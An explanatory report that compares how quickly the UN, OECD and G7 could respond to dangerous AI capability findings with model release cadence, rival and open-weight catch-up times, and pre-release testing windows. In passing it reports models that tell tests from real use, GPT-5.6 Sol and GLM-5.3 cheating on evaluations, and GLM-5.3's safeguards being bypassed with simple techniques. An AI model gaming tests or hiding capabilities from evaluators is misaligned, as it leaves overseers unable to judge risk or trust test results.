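# Decision speed of international bodies compared with frontier model release cycles

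## What the comparison measures

AI companies release new models several times a year, and a new model can sometimes do harmful things that no earlier one could. Governments that want to respond together must work through international bodies, whose members meet on a set schedule and often act only when nobody objects. Whether these bodies can decide in time depends on how long a response takes from start to finish and how long after a harmful capability is discovered a response can still prevent harm.

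### Frontier models and dangerous findings

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Early rules used training compute to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10^25. Newer definitions are based on capability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sets no fixed threshold. A newer US order calls for a classified test of cyber capability to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the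 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Defining the frontier by capability takes longer, because a model must be tested before anyone knows whether the rule covers it.

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence, from tests or from use, that a model can materially help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such evidence can be indirect. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report, though nobody had shown that they would.

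The US company Anthropic had more direct evidence in early 2026. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, dates the start of internal use to 24 February. In Anthropic's tests, the model autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release, offered the model to a few partners for defensive work, and announced it on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

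The developer usually learns of a capability first because it has the model before anyone else. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US early-warning system that draws on interviews with 66 experts, lists the other likely finders: evaluators under contract to the developer, such as the research organisation METR; government testers; and independent researchers, only some of whom get access before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before outside groups, including government organisations, tested it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking exercises, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

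No international body is on that list of finders. The UN or the G7 will normally hear of a finding from a company or a national government, if either chooses to pass it on. Sometimes there will be no finding to pass on before release. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until the public has the model.

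### Three bodies

The United Nations General Assembly consists of all 193 UN member states, each with one vote. Its resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations that bind no government, but its decisions on the UN's own budget and internal organs take effect.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has about forty member countries, most of them wealthy. Its council can adopt decisions that bind the members, but on AI it has used non-binding recommendations.

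The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its statements and codes are political promises without legal force.

A literature review, *International AI Institutions*, classes the OECD and the G7 as governance "clubs", which can often settle policy sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. This is plausible, and one can check it by measuring how long their decisions take. A drawback of their small membership is that it leaves out China.

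### The four steps of a response

"How fast can the G7 act?" sounds like a question about one meeting. A response in fact has four parts, and the meeting takes up only some of the time:

- notice, the days from the finding until the body's members know of it;
- verification, the days until someone the members trust has checked it;
- decision, the days until the body adopts an act;
- implementation, the days until that act changes what developers, users or defenders do.

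A venue, meaning any body or forum in which governments could decide on a response, is in time if

notice + verification + decision + implementation ≤ time available.

The time available is the number of days from the finding until a response can no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent. The count starts on the day of the finding, even if the venue learns of it later, so a developer that keeps a result private for a month uses up a month of the time available. Where two steps overlap, the shared days count once.

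Even giving notice can be difficult. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that companies hold back information even from their own government because they fear that officials will leak trade secrets and that their reputations will suffer. There is also a legal risk, because a tester who gets a model to infer classified nuclear information may commit an offence by obtaining it. Channels between countries are weaker still. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

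Verification is difficult because people do not agree on what they are verifying. Many of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal independently called the current definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague, and some noted that a test built for one company's model may not work on another's. Governments can shorten this step by accepting the developer's word, but they then face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

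Emergency planners divide the work in a similar way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Notice and verification belong to early warning, and decision and implementation belong to response. The sum above leaves out preparedness, which can save time because it happens before there is any finding. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" of AI developers, under which a predefined capability threshold triggers a predefined measure. If governments had agreed on such a threshold beforehand, the decision step after a finding would only involve confirming that the model had crossed it. A body that needs two years to write a rule might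 be able to apply it within days, provided somebody can verify the finding.

### Three deadlines

The time available depends on what the response is for, and three dates mark the main changes in what a response can still achieve.

Most people think of public release as the deadline. Before release, governments can press for a delay, more safeguards or fewer users. After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, but people who meant to misuse it have already had the chance. If a developer never releases the model, as Anthropic decided with Mythos Preview, this deadline no longer applies, but the other two do.

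The next relevant date is the day another developer matches the capability. Until then, an arrangement with one company contains the problem. After that, the restriction has to cover two companies, perhaps under two governments, and neither company gains much by holding back alone. If the second developer is Chinese, an agreement among G7 members does not cover it. Theft of the original model would have the same effect sooner.

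The next date to compare against is the day an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, matches the capability. Once copies are on private machines, no order can recall them. The remaining option is defence, such as patching software or getting companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures can still do a great deal of good, but they are a different kind of response and need different people.

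The rival and open-weight deadlines fall on the same day if the developer that catches up publishes its model's parameters. All three deadlines fall on the same day if the first model with the capability is open-weight.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a scenario in which a rival's progress sets the deadline. A company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and reports this to a government coordinator. The US cybersecurity agency CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws for patching. A year later an adversary builds a model of similar ability and attacks, but achieves very little. This outcome depends on the year between the company's discovery and the adversary's model, which was assumed rather than measured. If the gap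 had been three months, much of the infrastructure might still have been open to attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose a developer makes a finding on day 0. It plans to release the model on day 40, a rival will match the capability on day 150, and an open-weight model will do so on day 300. Two imaginary venues respond:

| Invented durations, in days | Notice | Verification | Decision | Implementation | Total |
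| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venue A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Venue B | 20 | 40 | 180 | 120 | 360 |

Venue A decides 50 days after the release and 60 days before the rival deadline. Venue B misses every deadline. If both could vote instantly, Venue A would take 60 days and still miss the release. Venue B would take 180 days, which meets the open-weight deadline but is 30 days late for the rival. Reformers tend to concentrate on voting rules, but in this example faster voting alone would not let either venue decide by the release date.

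### What counts as acting

News reports use "acted" to describe very different government responses to AI. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists most of the types of response: recommendations from the OECD, voluntary codes from the G7, a UN scientific panel that grew out of a 2024 General Assembly agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and a binding convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

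A statement is complete on the day it is published. It can warn people and put pressure on a company, but it can't keep a model off the market. A voluntary code asks for specific conduct and works only as far as developers choose to follow it. *International AI Institutions* points out that such norms can carry real force even though they can't be enforced like laws. A new body, such as a panel or an institute, can't do anything about a particular model until it has members, money and access, so its implementation step can be much longer than its decision step. To issue a binding order, a body needs legal authority over the company or over a government that has such authority, and the General Assembly has neither.

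This is why contrasting a treaty that takes years with a model that appears within months proves less than it seems to. It compares the slowest thing governments do with the shortest timescale on the developers' side. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, relays a complaint by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that an international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years. That was too long for a standard, but it doesn't indicate how long the G7 would need for a joint warning. The opposite mistake makes institutions look more effective than they are, because ministers can issue a statement within a week, before a model's release, and the company may still release it. A fair comparison requires choosing the kind of act first, then determining how long it takes and which of the three deadlines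 it could still meet.

### The pacing problem

The worry that governance can't keep up with technology is much older than frontier AI. In 1980 David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control", which Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes at length. Early in a technology's life, changing course is easy, but nobody can foresee the harm. Once the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that change is slow and expensive. Legal scholars later took up the part about speed. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the usual definition of the pacing problem, which is that technology moves faster than its governance and regulation. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies the idea to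 frontier AI, contrasting exponential development with institutions that change linearly.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race between law and technology because it implies that their progress can be measured on the same scale. She finds that people who say the law has fallen behind may mean any of four things: a new activity needs a special law, nobody knows how an existing law applies to it, an existing law covers too much or too little, or an existing law has lost its purpose. A court can often resolve uncertainty about how a law applies without new legislation. A dangerous-capability finding mostly creates a need for a special measure, and in that case the time taken to decide matters.

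Jones (2017) argues in *Does Technology Drive Law?* that if technology drove law, a given technology would lead to the same sequence of invention, strain and legal change wherever it arrived. She looked at technologies including the printing press, cameras, computers and drones, and found that the sequence varied with the country and its politics. This is evidence against a general rule that law lags behind technology, but it does not show that a particular body will act in time for a particular model. The only way to learn that is to count the days between the model's release and the body's decision.

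Another objection is that hurried decisions can make bad law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new technologies provoke fear and then hurried laws, which protect established firms and discourage experiment, when the general rules of the common law could have been enough. That may well be right for many uses of AI. It is less convincing for a capability that could do severe damage within days of release, because courts normally take up a case after somebody has been harmed. Still, a venue can meet every deadline and make a bad decision, so the sum of four durations cannot establish that its decisions are good.

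## How often frontier models appear and how fast their capabilities spread

Release dates and test scores give rough estimates of two of the deadlines: when a rival developer matches a capability and when an open-weight model does. The time between new models is easier to measure, but it is a poor substitute for either estimate.

### Records since September 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. From that day to 9 June 2026, thirteen models set records, meaning that each scored higher than every model released before it.

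| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Days since previous record | Days until another developer matched it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | – | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | 216 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 55 | 161 |
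| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 58 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | 47 |
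| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | over 65 |

The day counts are calculated from Epoch AI's release dates and scores. A model is matched on the day another developer releases one that scores at least as high.

The twelve gaps between records have a median of 52 days. The median fell from about 60 days for the first six gaps to about 45 for the last six, but the gaps did not shrink steadily. The shortest ended in April 2025. No model released after Claude Fable 5 had beaten it by mid-August 2026, when the data end.

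Claude Fable 5.1 probably set the next record. It was released on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, judging by the day counts for a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then overtook it, scoring 166 points to its 164, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). Claude Fable 5.2 set another record on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 174 points, against 169 for Astra after rescoring. At least three records were therefore set in the 153 days after Fable 5, an average of one every 51 days, which is almost exactly the earlier median.

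Some of these records are trivial. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. Epoch AI also revises its scores. In its May 2026 data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above GPT-5.3 Codex and would have counted as a record-setter in February, splitting a 28-day gap into two of 14 days. By September, Epoch AI had lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score enough to remove the record. Still, the typical interval hardly depends on such cases. If a model must beat the last record by a full point, nine gaps remain up to April 2026, and their median is 56 days. The stricter rule mainly lengthens the slow periods, leaving three gaps of more than 100 days instead of one.

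Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year before then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) instead tracks the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 40% in the 52 days between records and roughly tenfold in a year. If an international body spent a year writing a rule for today's models, the rule would apply to very different models by the time it was finished.

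A finding can go out of date without any new release. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study of 291 offensive cyber tasks. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to ten million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A tester with a small token budget could therefore clear a model that would be dangerous in the hands of an attacker with a larger one.

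### Which releases to count

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) analysed the same data under several counting rules, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when progress has not sped up. The choice of rule changes the measured interval between releases by more than a factor of ten. The table below applies five rules to the eight months from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to that of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026.

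| Releases counted | Release dates | Median gap in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every model in Epoch AI's data, from any developer | 45 | 4 |
| Every model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | 23 | 10.5 |
| Only the top models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 11 | 16 |
| Anthropic's Opus models | 5 | 63.5 |
| Record-setters | 5 | 48 |

Governments look much slower against the four-day figure than against the 63.5-day figure, so people can quote whichever suits their argument. Most of the 45 dates are for models well below the best of their time, including small, cheap versions such as GPT-5.4 Nano. These releases seldom introduce a new capability, though they can bring an existing one to people who couldn't get it before. The four-day figure is useful mainly for estimating testers' workload, since somebody must at least decide which new models deserve a closer look.

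The best way to measure the public-release deadline is by the time between releases in one developer's main line of models. The four gaps between Anthropic's Opus models were 73, 70, 42 and 57 days. If governments ask a company for a new safeguard and miss one release, they can expect another chance with it in about two months, though people will already have the earlier model by then.

How often models set overall records is a rough guide to how often a capability that no public model had might appear, and so how often the time available to respond might start again. The guide is imperfect because a general score can hide a jump in one field. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra held the overall record but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A model could also be the most dangerous in cyberattacks or biology without setting an overall record.

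None of these counts measures how long the leading company has before a rival catches up. Together, the three leading companies release a new top model about every 16 days. Each release gives one company a chance to catch up with another, but most don't change which company leads.

### How soon rival developers catch up

The last column of the table of records shows how long another developer took to match each record. In the first twelve cases, this took between 16 and 216 days, with a median of about 104. The median is twice the gap between records because OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records and often broke its own.

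The median is sensitive to tiny differences in score. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro, so Anthropic does not count as having caught up until April. If a score within half a point counts as a match, the median drops to 77 days. Suppose a venue learns of the finding on the day of release and needs 90 days for all four steps of its response. It would have finished before the rival caught up in eight of the twelve cases under the strict rule and in five under the looser one. A venue that needs 360 days would have been late in all twelve cases under either rule.

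Dangerous capabilities can spread at a different speed from general ones. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Mythos Preview 165 points and GPT-5.5 162 on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing.

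It is harder to say when OpenAI fully caught up. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that GPT-5.6 Sol, from 9 July, scored 83.6% on the security benchmark CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. By late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, clearly above Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a three-point gap between two models in April may not mean much.

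If GPT-5.5 was close enough to Anthropic's model to matter, an arrangement with Anthropic alone would have contained the problem for 16 days after the announcement, or 58 days after Anthropic began using the model internally. If not, governments had perhaps three to six months. The general data support the longer estimate as the norm, but a venue that relied on it in April could have badly overestimated how much time it had.

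### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's main estimate is that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

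That standard is generous, and the lag grew to six months when the researchers required the open model to score higher outright. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier advances 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI adds two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

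To compare models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, AISI gave them 70 short tasks that each test one skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

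The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, a lag of 131 days, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of 187 days. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months for open models in its study of cyber tasks.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest and longest of the cyber estimates. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scores 160, which places it between two earlier closed models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Much of the apparent conflict with AISI's finding that the gap is narrowing comes from the date of measurement, because Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for weeks. Raschka distinguishes the lag at release from the lag at a later date. Kimi K3.1 Pro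 was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed.

A deadline should be based on the lag on the day the weights are released, since that is when control ends. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. Counting from about 28 August, the model was 127 days behind GPT-5.5 and 176 days behind GPT-5.4, a lag of four to six months that is well within AISI's range.

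Lags in general capability vary more from model to model. Raschka measured each open model against the first public closed model to reach the same score. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released only a month before Ergo, was 64 days behind, so it is hard to see a trend in either direction. A government that plans for the average lag of four months should expect to have only two months sometimes.

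### When open weights reached Mythos Preview's level

GLM-5.3 is also a direct test of the open-weight deadline for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) gives their figures. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On 100 harder tasks, the success rate was 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

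Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that an open-weight competitor is dangerous, but Epoch AI's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a closed test environment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The model failed to do the same with Chrome.

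GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. It remains five points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model completed some multi-stage attacks but broke the test's instructions in other evaluations. Such violations make benchmark scores less trustworthy. The most defensible reading is that open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview in building exploits about 143 days after its announcement, but had not matched it across cybersecurity as a whole by October.

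Close may be enough for an attacker. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques.

### Models that the public has not seen

All these measurements are based on public releases, but companies have stronger models in private. Mythos Preview is not in Epoch AI's table of records, although Anthropic was using it from 24 February 2026, more than three months before Fable 5 set its record. A model can also have two release dates. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, as Mantell and Stewart note.

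Keeping new models private distorts estimates of the rival deadline only when companies do it for different lengths of time. If two companies each keep a new model private for six weeks, the gap between their releases equals the gap between the dates they finished the models. If a rival holds its model for longer, release dates make it look further behind than it is. It may have matched the capability well before anyone outside the company knows, and could then release the model at any moment or have it stolen.

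The open-weight deadline is instead the day the weights become public, so any time the first developer spends with its model before announcing it adds to the time available. About 185 days passed between the start of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, 42 more than between Mythos Preview's announcement and that release. Governments could use those extra days only after Anthropic had told them of the finding.

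## How long testers have before release

Public release is usually the first of the three deadlines. Outside testers with early access are the people best placed, apart from the developer, to raise an alarm before then. The test window, which runs from a tester's first access to a model until its public release, has mostly lasted between one and four weeks in cases where both dates are public. Testers seldom get to work for the whole window.

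### From first access to launch

A test starts when the developer gives an outside group access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, and could read the model's raw reasoning. The version without guardrails matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

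The group then builds and runs its tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives typical times for tests inside the companies. Comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks can take a few days. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks to test for particular skills that attackers lack, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. If the early results are worrying, the testers need extra time to investigate and consult experts. In the most realistic tests, novices attempt the steps of a simulated attack with and without the model's help. These tests cost so much that the forum doubts companies can run them on every model.

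Next, the testers write up their results and the developer checks the draft. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that the review was for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

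The developer then decides whether to launch. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes outside testers' results as one input to that decision. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners.

According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on the results. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR took ten days to reach preliminary findings, which left OpenAI five days to respond before release.

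### Documented testing times

Most of the figures below come from miclchen, who quotes system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 helped compile them and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong. The Fable 5 figure comes from Anthropic's system card. The last column shows the number of days between first access and release where both dates are public.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time spent testing | Days from access to release |
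| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | METR | 12 days | 15 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | about a week | not stated |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | not stated |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | three weeks | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | AISI | less than a week | 7 |
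| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | two weeks | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 (safeguards only) | Jun 2026 | AISI | a few hours plus about two days | not stated |

Eight of the twelve tests took eight days or less. The longest were in 2025, and none of the last four took more than eight days. This apparent decline may partly reflect a change in testers, since METR did most of the earlier tests, while AISI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, did the later ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, is better evidence of a decline. It quotes some testers as saying they now had far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

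The record for later models is less complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from tests by SecureBio, AISI, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, but not how long the testers had. OpenAI released that model in stages. According to R&D World, the company gave GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June, 13 days before the full release, and said it would continue testing during the preview. A staged release gives testers more time without delaying the first customers.

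AISI had no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but gave similar US organisations access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its US counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, US testing would only partly make up for AISI's absence.

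### The standard of 20 business days

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, another 2025 standard, uses the same figure for "substantially novel systems".

Only the GPT-5 window met the standard of 20 business days. METR first got access 20 business days before the release and actively tested for about 15 of them. Public sources don't make clear whether its access lasted until launch day. AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5, including six business days, which is less than a third of the standard. It had three business days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the standard.

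A short test is easier to justify when the new model is only slightly better than one that testers have already examined. The Frontier Model Forum recommends streamlined assessments in such cases, and AEF-1 applies its figure only to novel systems. But people learn how novel a model is partly by testing it. Although developers get early clues from benchmark scores during training, an outside tester with three days has to rely on the developer's interpretation of them.

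Four-week tests would also strain the testers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released top models on 11 dates in the 242 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. A 28-day test for each date would add up to 308 days of testing, so an institute would often have to run two tests at once.

### Why access overstates working time

A tester with a week's access may spend only a few days testing. CAISI had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, and the system card says only that this included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Axios found that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. They soon hit its cap on requests and can't run large evaluations before the release.

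The model may also change during the test. METR started working with o1-preview six days after o1-mini, and its time with both ended on the same day. SecureBio had to assess two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies that tested Fable 5's safeguards, had an attack that worked on an earlier version of them. Making it work on the version Anthropic planned to launch took five days, which would be most of an eight-day window.

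AISI also had limited time to test Fable 5. It described its findings as interim results from a "compressed testing window" and had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. When Anthropic released the model, AISI's testers had partly got around the safeguards and were still working on the rest.

Sometimes the tests are too easy. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Writing harder tests is slow and can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which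 can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Extra days may not help testers if the model cheats by exploiting flaws in the test environment. METR's 2025 test of GPT-5 produced a time horizon (METR's measure of task length) of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a number. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR called none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

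Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it decided that a weak result would be worse than none. It received a first checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and it expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop. Anthropic was free to release the model without Apollo's assessment and did so on 5 February. Apollo therefore had access for at most 12 days before release, and it has indicated that it had less time than that.

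Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows and limited access to testing being voluntary. He told Axios that companies let testers in by choice, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." A tester that demands four weeks risks getting no access.

### Windows that nobody reports

The table leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed, and miclchen warns that there were many. The published windows could therefore be shorter than normal, because testers who feel rushed have a reason to mention it as a caveat, or longer, because a company that gave its testers very little time has a reason not to disclose it.

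The twelve rows also cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google, miclchen found only that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. The list has no figures for Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Cases where testers had no time before release are especially easy to miss, because there is no test to report.

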